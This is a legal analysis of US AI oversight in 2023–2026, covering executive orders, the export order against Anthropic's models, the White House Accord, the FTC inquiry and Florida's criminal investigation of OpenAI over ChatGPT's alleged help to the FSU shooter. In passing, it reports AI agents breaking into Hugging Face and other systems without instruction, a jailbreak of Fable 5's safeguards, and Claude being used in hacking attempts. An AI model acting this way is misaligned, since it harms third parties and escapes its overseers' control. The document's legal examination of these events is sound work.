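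The biggest difference is in the legal duties that prosecutors can enforce. Pipeline operators and aircraft makers owed a federal agency records and truthful answers before anything went wrong. No federal statute creates a comparable set of duties for frontier AI. The general law against false statements, section 1001 of title 18, already covers a developer that knowingly lies to a federal official about something important, even in a voluntary meeting, but it does not require the developer to attend.

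## Federal policy without a frontier AI statute, 2023 to 2026

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on their most powerful models. The requirement lasted just under fifteen months. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can bind a private company only if Congress has given the president that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defense and collect information about what it can produce.

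The duty applied to companies that trained, or planned to train, a model above a compute threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. No publicly known model exceeded the higher threshold at the time. A covered company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. For testing, the order required only that a company hand over its results, although Linklaters, a law firm, describes the rules as testing and reporting requirements. No model had to pass a test, and the order gave officials no power to block a release after a bad result.

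The penalties were also light. Under the Defense Production Act, a company that willfully withholds information faces a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual can also get up to a year in prison. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. Critics argued that Congress had written the Act to secure military supplies, not to supervise software. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which did not require a vote in Congress.

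### The Take It Down Act

Congress passed one criminal law addressing AI in 2025, the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on May 19. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It covers real photographs and "digital forgeries" made with AI or other software. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors.

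The Act also requires platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced this requirement since May 2026.

The Act imposes no duties on a company for developing an image model. It criminalizes publishing a forgery or threatening to publish one, so a company that sells access to a model commits no offense under the Act when a customer uses it to make a forgery. The customer commits an offense only by publishing the forgery or threatening to. Prosecutors could try to charge the developer with aiding and abetting, but they would have to show that it meant to help the crime succeed, which is hard to prove of a company with millions of customers. A company that runs both a model and a social network has the removal duty only because it runs the network.

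### Attempts to displace state law

In the same month, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal safety rules, and removing it did not create any federal safety rules either.

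Trump then pursued the same goal through the executive branch. In Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, he declared that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving the federal broadband money left over after they have paid for building networks.

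The order did not cancel any state law, because only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can displace one. The task force has to persuade a judge that a particular state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and the second argument is harder to make without a federal AI statute. Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force on January 9, 2026. According to Pillsbury (2026), by June the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenging Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

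Political pressure may have achieved more than litigation. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican legislator's bill on frontier AI, which it called "unfixable". The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. The letter had no legal force, and the bill might have failed anyway. Its sponsor later defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

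On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Congress had not enacted it by the end of November. By then, sponsors of the House bill closest to what the industry wanted were rewriting it so that it would not override stronger state laws, and voters had elected a Democratic House majority for the Congress that begins in January 2027.

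### The case for relying on existing law

A serious argument supports the administration's view. Fraud, extortion and hacking are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses. The criminal knows what he intends, while a developer with hundreds of millions of users usually does not know what each of them intends. Punishing the criminal leaves everyone else free to use the tool and the developer free to improve it. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

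Trump set out both parts of this policy in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize enforcing the federal laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer".

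Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, gives a reason for patience that does not depend on the industry's interests. She told the Wall Street Journal that nobody quite understands what the technology is doing to society, and that legislators who act without that knowledge are "legislating from the hip". The animal-testing rule for drugs, which lasted a long time, shows that this risk is real, but a duty to report incidents would supply some of the missing knowledge.

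The evidence for the cost argument is weaker. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue, which the group's economist attributed to faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the association's assumptions. The estimate also compares one national standard with many state ones, so it doesn't support having no standard at all.

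Existing law works best against a user in the United States who leaves records of a plainly criminal purpose, and much less well against a user who is out of reach. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in attempts to break into about thirty organizations. American prosecutors can indict foreign government hackers but can rarely arrest them, so the threat of punishment is weak. Prevention then depends mostly on the developer's safeguards, and no federal law requires a developer to have any.

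Other harms occur without any wrongdoing by a user. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though no customer had told them to attack anyone. In other cases the user is the victim, as when a teenager dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. Punishing misuse cannot address either kind of harm, because the only possible defendant is the company that built or ran the system.

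Defenders of existing law can reply that victims may sue. This is a good answer when the victim is identifiable and the company is rich, but it concedes that developers should pay for harms their products cause, which is itself a constraint on development. The choice is then between duties that a legislature announces in advance and duties that judges and juries set one case at a time, after the harm. Businesses often prefer the first because they can plan for it.

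The administration also soon departed from its own position. Section 3(c) of the June order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had limited access to Mythos 5, its most advanced model at the time, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was a public version with extra safeguards. A company that the government trusted, which CNN identified as Amazon, reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic answered that the jailbreaks were "simple" and that other public models had similar weaknesses (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*).

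On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access to the two models without a license. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by cutting off access to both models for all customers, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the ban the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

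The order was an "is informed" letter, which the department can use to privately notify one company that it needs a license for a certain kind of export. The letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, cited two legal authorities. The first was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. The second was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

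Neither fits easily, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Section 744.22 is about particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality and did not identify a military-intelligence use that the models made possible. A more basic problem is that an export has to move something. Export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, but only if someone releases the technology. A Fable user receives answers to questions but never sees the weights or the source code. The department had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

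The government could respond that access lets a rival copy the model through distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this to Claude. The essay counters that the rules for foreigners in the United States exclude object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Alan Rozenshtein, a co-author of the primer on AI policy discussed earlier, has suggested that a model's individual answers might instead count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a controlled item. But the letter named the models, not their answers. The essay concludes that the order's legal backing was "novel and uncertain".

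In its last days, the Biden administration created a more suitable rule, an export category for the weights of advanced models, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. Even that rule would have covered only the weights, leaving open whether access to a model through a website counts as an export.

The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action, so a challenger generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. Commerce began to ease the order on June 26, when it let selected American organizations use Mythos, and withdrew the whole order on June 30. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the standoff lasted 18 days.

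Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes the letter. A statute might impose similar duties on every developer, but these applied to only one company, and the government obtained its agreement while its best products were off the market.

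The episode shows that the executive branch can stop a model quickly, before anyone has proved a harm, which no prosecutor can do. The government did not publish enough to judge whether the shutdown prevented any attacks. An export control is a strange tool for the purpose, because it cannot keep a model from an American criminal.

The developers objected to the method more than to oversight itself. Anthropic asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", in a statement that EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Both companies had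 money at stake, so their complaints are not neutral evidence. But Anthropic asked for a law under which the government could block its products, which suggests that it considered the absence of such a law worse.

### Voluntary testing and the White House Accord

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 also sets up tests that developers may decline. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified benchmarks to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The administration introduced the resulting framework in August, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as one of the administration's most substantial efforts at a formal review. The Commerce Department's Center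 for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models before release under voluntary agreements, which, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Neither program is designed to test whether a chatbot harms vulnerable users.

Ropes & Gray (2026) called the June order "voluntary in form" but referred to its "mandatory implications" in the title of its analysis. The restriction on Anthropic made those implications more concrete, because a developer that turns down a test now knows that the Commerce Department may send it a letter. This puts some pressure on developers to take part, but the pressure is unpredictable, and those that do take part still have no legal duty to fix what the testers find.

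On September 29, 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed several intrusions by their agents, Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign.

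Each signatory promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for unintended access to other systems, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator would also check the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board would receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems. This resembles the way public companies control their accounts, except in enforcement. Securities law makes financial audits compulsory, and a federal board inspects the auditors. Under the Accord, each company works with its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document specifies no common testing method. The Accord also does not require anyone to publish the results.

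Trump called the Accord "morally" binding, while House Speaker Mike Johnson described its commitments as voluntary, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The Accord leaves room for Congress or agencies to turn its measures into law later. Until then, consumer law may be the best way to enforce it in court. If a company falsely advertised that it followed the Accord, the FTC could challenge the claim as deceptive, as it has often done with companies that broke their own privacy policies.

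### What the FTC can do

The day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating AI companies. Curi's *Scoop* (2026), published by Axios on October 15, reported that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, and the agency plans to seek testimony from senior executives. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the start of the investigation to the summer. If a company ignores such a demand, a court can order it to comply and hold it in contempt if it still refuses, so the inquiry may produce records that no voluntary program would.

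The FTC's main power comes from section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC does not have to prove intent under either test. A developer that exaggerated the safety of a chatbot for children could fail the deception test, and one that released the chatbot with a known danger that would have cost little to fix could fail the unfairness test. An AI agent's intrusion into another company's servers fits section 5 less well, because the unfairness test concerns injury to consumers.

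FTC investigations can end in civil penalties, as ABC News reported, but the agency generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It can seek penalties when a company violates an earlier FTC order, knowingly breaks a specific FTC rule, or engages in a practice it knew the FTC had already ruled unlawful in a fully litigated case against someone else. The maximum penalty, which the agency set in January 2025, is $53,088 per violation, so a thousand violations could cost up to about $53 million.

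In 2012, Facebook paid nothing to settle FTC charges that it had deceived users about privacy. In 2019, it paid $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had violated the order from the 2012 case. For an AI company with no earlier order, a first case might bring little more than an order to behave better in future.

The FTC also cannot easily recover consumers' money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the agency had long used to obtain refunds in court authorizes only injunctions. The agency can still seek refunds for violations of its rules, or after a longer administrative case if the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It could write a rule on AI safety under section 5, with penalties for first violations, but Congress requires extra hearings and findings for such rules, which can take years. In the Take It Down Act, Congress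 gave the agency first-offense penalties without a new rulemaking by treating a platform's failure to remove an image as a violation of an existing FTC rule.

The FTC's recent record also gives some reason to doubt how far it will go. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a review of the agency's earlier investigations and orders to find any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake product reviews, on the ground that a tool's potential for misuse did not make it unlawful. The FTC can distinguish the 2026 inquiry from Rytr because the inquiry concerns what AI systems actually did. But holding developers responsible for what users do would conflict with the agency's reasoning in Rytr.

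### The task forces

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, a panel that Trump announced in early October 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and on September 29 he ordered agencies to use it where the law allows. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the panel, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState, reports that the Force has 120 days to recommend the federal government's role in regulating AI. That period ends around the start of February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

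At its first meeting in mid-October, the Force commissioned a study of three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of the models. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that it also set up committees, including one on law enforcement and accountability. Clayton said the members had agreed on a path for ensuring that companies implement the Accord. He can ask companies what they have done and embarrass those that have done nothing, but the Accord gives him no power to penalize them.

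The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum dated October 13 and released on November 5. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the group coordinates criminal and civil cases that involve AI, recommends priorities, and takes over the work of the task force that Bondi announced in January. It will also write guidance on when to prosecute and how to judge a company's compliance measures. It may require prosecutors to notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges.

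The guidance could give many developers a reason to test their models and report incidents if it promised more lenient treatment to those that did. Prosecutors already use this method with corporate compliance programs in other fields. But it works only to the extent that developers fear being charged, and the memorandum's stated targets are mostly those who misuse AI, such as foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters. The memorandum also mentions corporate actors engaged in "other unlawful conduct", but the task force cannot outlaw conduct that Congress has left lawful.

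### What each measure binds

Of the measures that the executive branch took in 2026, only the export order and the FTC's demands compelled a developer to do anything.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Commerce Department; Justice Department for willful violations, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals | Commerce withdrew it on June 30, 2026 |
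| Model testing under Executive Order 14409 | Agencies; developers only as far as they agree | Nobody can force a developer to take part | A developer can decline, or a president can revoke the order |
| White House Accord | Six companies, by promise only | No court or agency directly | A signatory can stop complying without breaking the law |
| FTC inquiry | Companies that receive demands | The FTC, through a federal court | The FTC closes it, settles or brings a case |
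| Super Intelligence Force | No company | The president, over its members | Recommendations are due after 120 days |
| Justice Department task force | Federal prosecutors | The attorney general | The attorney general can dissolve it |

### What only a statute can supply

The president can revise or cancel most of these measures alone, and courts can stop an agency that stretches an old law too far. Several things would need an act of Congress:

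- A duty on every frontier developer to test its models before release and to act on the results. Biden's order went no further than reporting, and even that relied on a law about defense production.
- A power to delay or stop a release inside the United States on safety grounds, with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal.
- New federal crimes, such as concealing a serious incident that a developer had a duty to report.
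- Civil penalties for a developer's first violation, without years of FTC rulemaking beforehand.
- A general displacement of state AI laws, whether of all of them or only of those weaker than the federal standard.
- Protection for employees who report a dangerous model when their company has broken no existing law.
- An agency with its own inspectors and budget, and with powers over developers that a new president cannot revoke on the first day in office.

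## The Florida criminal investigation of OpenAI, from April 2026

On April 17, 2025, a gunman at Florida State University in Tallahassee killed two men, Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales, and wounded six others. Police arrested Phoenix Ikner, a student and the stepson of a local sheriff's deputy. Investigators say he used his stepmother's former service weapon, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. A year later, Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over what ChatGPT had told Ikner.

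Ikner had used ChatGPT for more than a year. The Florida Phoenix, a news site, reviewed 13,000 messages between them, dating from March 2024 to minutes before the shooting, Orlando Weekly reports. In the final hours, according to WPTV, he asked about suicide, when the student union was busiest, and how the country would react to a shooting at the university. Prosecutors believe that ChatGPT also advised him on guns and ammunition and on when and where he would find the most potential victims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Florida's attorney general launches criminal probe into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*.

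### The investigation and its status

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, announced a general inquiry into OpenAI in early April 2026. On April 21 he announced that his Office of Statewide Prosecution had opened a criminal investigation. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as saying, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." He conceded at a news conference that ChatGPT is not a person and that his office was entering "uncharted territory". Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports that he was considering charges against the corporation. Uthmeier had been appointed by the governor and was running for election that November, so he had a political reason to publicize the investigation, whatever its legal merits.

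OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and denied responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". The company also said that after learning of the shooting, it found an account it believed was Ikner's and volunteered the information to the police.

The state's subpoena demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm others or themselves and on reporting crimes to the police, with the date of every policy change. It also asked for organizational charts, lists of employees who worked on ChatGPT, and the company's public statements about the shooting. These records could show who was responsible for handling threats and what rules they were supposed to follow. The published list of requested records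 does not include safety-test results or employees' messages, which would be better evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew about the danger.

By early December 2026, there was no public report of criminal charges against OpenAI or anyone who worked there. The Florida Attorney General's Office had described the investigation as ongoing on June 1, when it announced a separate consumer-protection suit against the company. In September, Uthmeier said he would seek new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). The proposal may indicate that he considers the present law inadequate, since a prosecutor with a clear case under existing statutes would have less need for a new one.

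Prosecutors have some reason to wait. Florida sets no deadline for charging a felony that resulted in a death, and Chaney (2026) reports in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* that Ikner's trial has slipped to June 2027. The two cases also affect each other. According to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*, Ikner's lawyers asked in October for all the evidence from the investigation of ChatGPT, including anything that might bear on his guilt or sentence, and the parties argued over the request on December 1. Although Florida can consistently claim that Ikner murdered two people and that OpenAI helped him, evidence that the chatbot encouraged a troubled young man would also help his lawyers argue against a death sentence.

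The Office of Statewide Prosecution may also have to defend its authority to bring a case. Florida law generally limits it to crimes that occur in, or affect, at least two of the state's judicial circuits, but the gunman fired every shot in one circuit. The office could argue that OpenAI's conduct reached users throughout Florida, or it could leave any charge to Jack Campbell, the local prosecutor who is trying Ikner.

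### What each charge would require

Florida prosecutors could try to charge OpenAI with aiding the murders or with manslaughter by culpable negligence. The charges differ in what the state must prove.

| | Aiding the murders | Manslaughter by culpable negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Florida statute | Section 777.011 | Section 782.07 |
| Act | Helping, encouraging or advising the gunman | Grossly careless conduct, or failure to perform a legal duty |
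| State of mind | A conscious intent that the crime take place | Reckless disregard for human life |
| Link to the deaths | The help or encouragement reached the gunman and had some effect | The deaths would not have happened without the conduct and were closely enough connected to it |

A first-degree murder charge, though more serious than manslaughter, might carry no usable punishment for a company, because Florida's general fines statute excludes capital felonies and a company cannot go to prison. The maximum fine for manslaughter is ordinarily $10,000, but a court can instead impose a fine of twice the offender's financial gain or twice the victim's financial loss.

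### Aiding the murders

Under the first statute, the principals statute, a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. ChatGPT wrote the answers, but Florida's definition of a person includes corporations and not software. Respondeat superior makes a company answer for a crime by an employee or other agent, but a chatbot cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors therefore need to find a human act at OpenAI. They might point to the decision to release ChatGPT, the choice of rules for questions about weapons, or the decision to keep the service running without a better way to detect a planned attack. People at the company made these decisions for users in general, and no public evidence shows that an employee read Ikner's questions before the shooting.

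Uthmeier's comparison does not account for this difficulty. A friend who answered Ikner's questions could be guilty of murder only if the friend understood the plan and meant to help, so a shop clerk who explained how a gun worked to an apparently ordinary customer would not be guilty. The comparison is most persuasive if the whole conversation made the plan obvious. Even then, it shows only what a human reader would have understood, and perhaps no one at OpenAI read the conversation.

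Intent is a bigger problem because Florida's standard jury instructions require "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and words or acts meant to bring it about. A manager who knew that some customers might misuse ChatGPT, and regretted it, does not have that intent. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, likewise concludes that knowledge combined with indifference is usually not enough for aiding liability in general.

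Two federal prosecutions described in the guide illustrate the difference between helping customers commit crimes and providing them an ordinary service. Backpage ran a website for classified advertisements, many of them for prostitution. Its staff edited the advertisements to remove explicit language and coached customers on getting past the site's own moderators. Two officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others. FedEx shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it treated the pharmacies like its other customers. The Justice Department dropped its case four days into the trial, after the judge expressed doubt that prosecutors could prove intent.

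*Artificial Guilt?* identifies three factors that separated the cases: how detailed the help was, whether it served mainly criminals, and whether the company had built its business around serving them. Ikner received detailed answers to his own questions, which makes ChatGPT look more like Backpage. But OpenAI offers the same service to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom use it lawfully, and nobody has produced evidence that it designed ChatGPT to attract killers. Prosecutors would also have to explain how a machine's detailed answers show what any person intended.

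Causation is easier to prove under this statute because the prosecution only has to show that ChatGPT's answers actually assisted or encouraged Ikner, not that he would have refrained from the crime without them. OpenAI's point that the information was public therefore does little to rebut causation, just as a getaway driver is guilty even if the robber could have found another way to escape. That the information was public matters more as evidence of innocent intent, since people routinely answer factual questions without wanting to assist a crime.

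### What the Supreme Court requires of suppliers

Two Supreme Court rulings make a charge of aiding look even more difficult. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub that killed 39 people. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an antiterrorism law that allows suits against anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to certain terrorist acts. The group had used the platforms to recruit and raise money, and the relatives alleged that the companies knew this and did too little to stop it.

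The Court unanimously ruled for the companies. Aiding requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", as Just Security quotes the opinion. The platforms had given the terrorists the same services as everyone else. Their recommendation software matched posts to users' interests without treating the Islamic State differently, and the justices did not regard that as active help with the attack. The justices allowed that a supplier's help could, in another case, be so extensive and systematic that a court could infer participation.

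*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) concerned a more dangerous product. Mexico claimed that American gun manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to cartel gun traffickers. Federal law blocks most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their guns, but it has an exception for manufacturers that cause the harm by knowingly violating a gun-sales law. Mexico tried to use this exception by accusing the manufacturers of aiding illegal sales.

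Mexico also lost unanimously. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that its complaint did not plausibly show that the manufacturers had taken part in the illegal sales and wanted them to succeed. Mexico had not identified specific criminal sales they had assisted. Their failure to police dealers more strictly was inaction, which ordinarily does not count as aiding unless a separate duty requires action. The same reasoning would protect OpenAI from the accusation that it should have watched its users more closely, as long as no law required it to.

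ChatGPT composed its answers for Ikner, whereas Twitter delivered posts that other people had written and a gun maker does not advise the buyer on where to go. This difference helps prosecutors, because a court could reasonably call composing those answers active assistance. The state would still need to prove that someone at OpenAI intended the result.

*Direct Sales v. United States* (1943) suggests what evidence might be enough. The Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that sold morphine by mail to a small-town doctor in quantities far beyond any normal medical need and encouraged the large orders with discounts. The closest equivalent for OpenAI would be an employee who recognized that a user was preparing an attack and deliberately kept helping him.

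*Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* were civil cases about federal statutes, so neither binds a Florida court in a criminal case. *Smith & Wesson* is the more relevant of the two because the underlying gun offenses were crimes and the Court applied the federal criminal rule on aiding. In *Taamneh*, the Court interpreted a civil statute but drew its concept of aiding from older case law, some of it criminal. Florida judges can read their own statute more broadly. But Florida's standard jury instructions require conscious intent, and the plaintiffs in both cases lost at a stage where they only had to make plausible allegations, whereas a prosecutor would have to prove the same kind of claim beyond a reasonable doubt.

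### Manslaughter by culpable negligence

Manslaughter is the more plausible charge, because prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the shooting to happen. Florida has accused a company of homicide before. In 1996, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Everglades, killing 110 people. State prosecutors charged SabreTech, the maintenance contractor that had mishandled oxygen generators in the cargo, with murder and manslaughter, but dropped those charges in 2001. SabreTech pleaded no contest to one state hazardous-waste offense and agreed to donate $500,000. Like the Boeing case, this one ended with an offense that depended on a regulatory statute.

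The act would again have to be a human decision at OpenAI, but here a careless one could be enough. Releasing a model that gave tactical help to people who seemed violent might qualify. Failing to monitor conversations or call the police would qualify only if OpenAI had a legal duty to do so, so prosecutors have a reason to base the charge on the release instead.

Culpable negligence means more than ordinary carelessness. Under Florida's jury instructions, the conduct must be "gross and flagrant" and show an utter disregard for the safety of others, and the defendant must have known, or reasonably should have known, that it was likely to cause death or great bodily injury. Because the defendant need not have known of the danger, the offense is somewhat easier to prove than recklessness under the Model Penal Code. An executive who never considered the danger might still be guilty if that failure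 was extreme.

OpenAI surely knew that some violent people would use ChatGPT, but prosecutors would need more specific evidence to prove recklessness. Car companies know that some customers will drive drunk, and juries do not ordinarily treat selling cars as reckless. Stronger evidence would be, for example, tests in which the model kept giving advice after a user had revealed plans for an attack, followed by a decision to release it unchanged. *Artificial Guilt?* contrasts two cases. Marjorie Knoller ignored repeated warnings about her dogs, which had been out of control or threatened people or other dogs in about 30 incidents before they killed a neighbor in San Francisco. A jury convicted her of murder and involuntary manslaughter. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber after its self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and charged the distracted backup driver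 instead. So far, nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI received warnings comparable to Knoller's about Ikner or about the way ChatGPT answered him.

Even if prosecutors showed that OpenAI made a reckless decision, they would also have to prove that the decision caused the deaths. Ikner allegedly had access to a gun at home, and much of what he asked about was easy to learn elsewhere, so OpenAI could plausibly argue that he would have carried out the attack anyway. Prosecutors might do better with evidence that the chatbot encouraged him over many months than with the factual answers it gave on the last day, because a search engine could have given him those answers but not necessarily the apparent companionship. Ikner could help settle this by testifying about his reasons, but a jury might not believe him because he has a strong interest in blaming the chatbot while he faces a death sentence.

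The other difficulty is the shooter's own decision to shoot. In *Velazquez v. State* (1990), a Florida appeals court threw out a vehicular-homicide charge against a man whose opponent in a drag race had died. After the race, the opponent had turned his car around, sped back and driven through a guardrail, and the court thought it unjust to blame the survivor for that choice. By this reasoning, a deliberate mass shooting would even more clearly break the causal link between ChatGPT's answers and the deaths.

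In Michigan, by contrast, juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter in 2024 for the deaths of four students whom their teenage son shot at his high school. An appeals court had allowed the trials because a jury could find the shooting reasonably foreseeable. The parents had given their son access to the gun, and on the morning of the attack the school had shown them his violent drawings and urged them to get him help. The case shows that a defendant can sometimes be convicted of manslaughter for deaths caused by another person's crime. But the Crumbleys were responsible for one child and had alarming information about him. Prosecutors would need to show why OpenAI should have foreseen what this particular user, or a user very like him, was about to do.

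### The First Amendment

OpenAI could also argue that the Constitution protects ChatGPT's answers. Publishing facts about guns, past shootings and busy buildings is lawful. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish advocacy of crime only when the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and the words are likely to produce it. A factual answer about opening hours or ammunition would rarely meet that test.

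Prosecutors can respond that *Brandenburg* does not protect speech used to carry out a crime, such as telling a burglar the code for an alarm. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court applied this principle to the publisher of *Hit Man*, a book whose instructions a contract killer had followed when he murdered three people. The court allowed the families' suit against the publisher for aiding the murders to proceed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals and knew they would use the book, and OpenAI has made no such concession.

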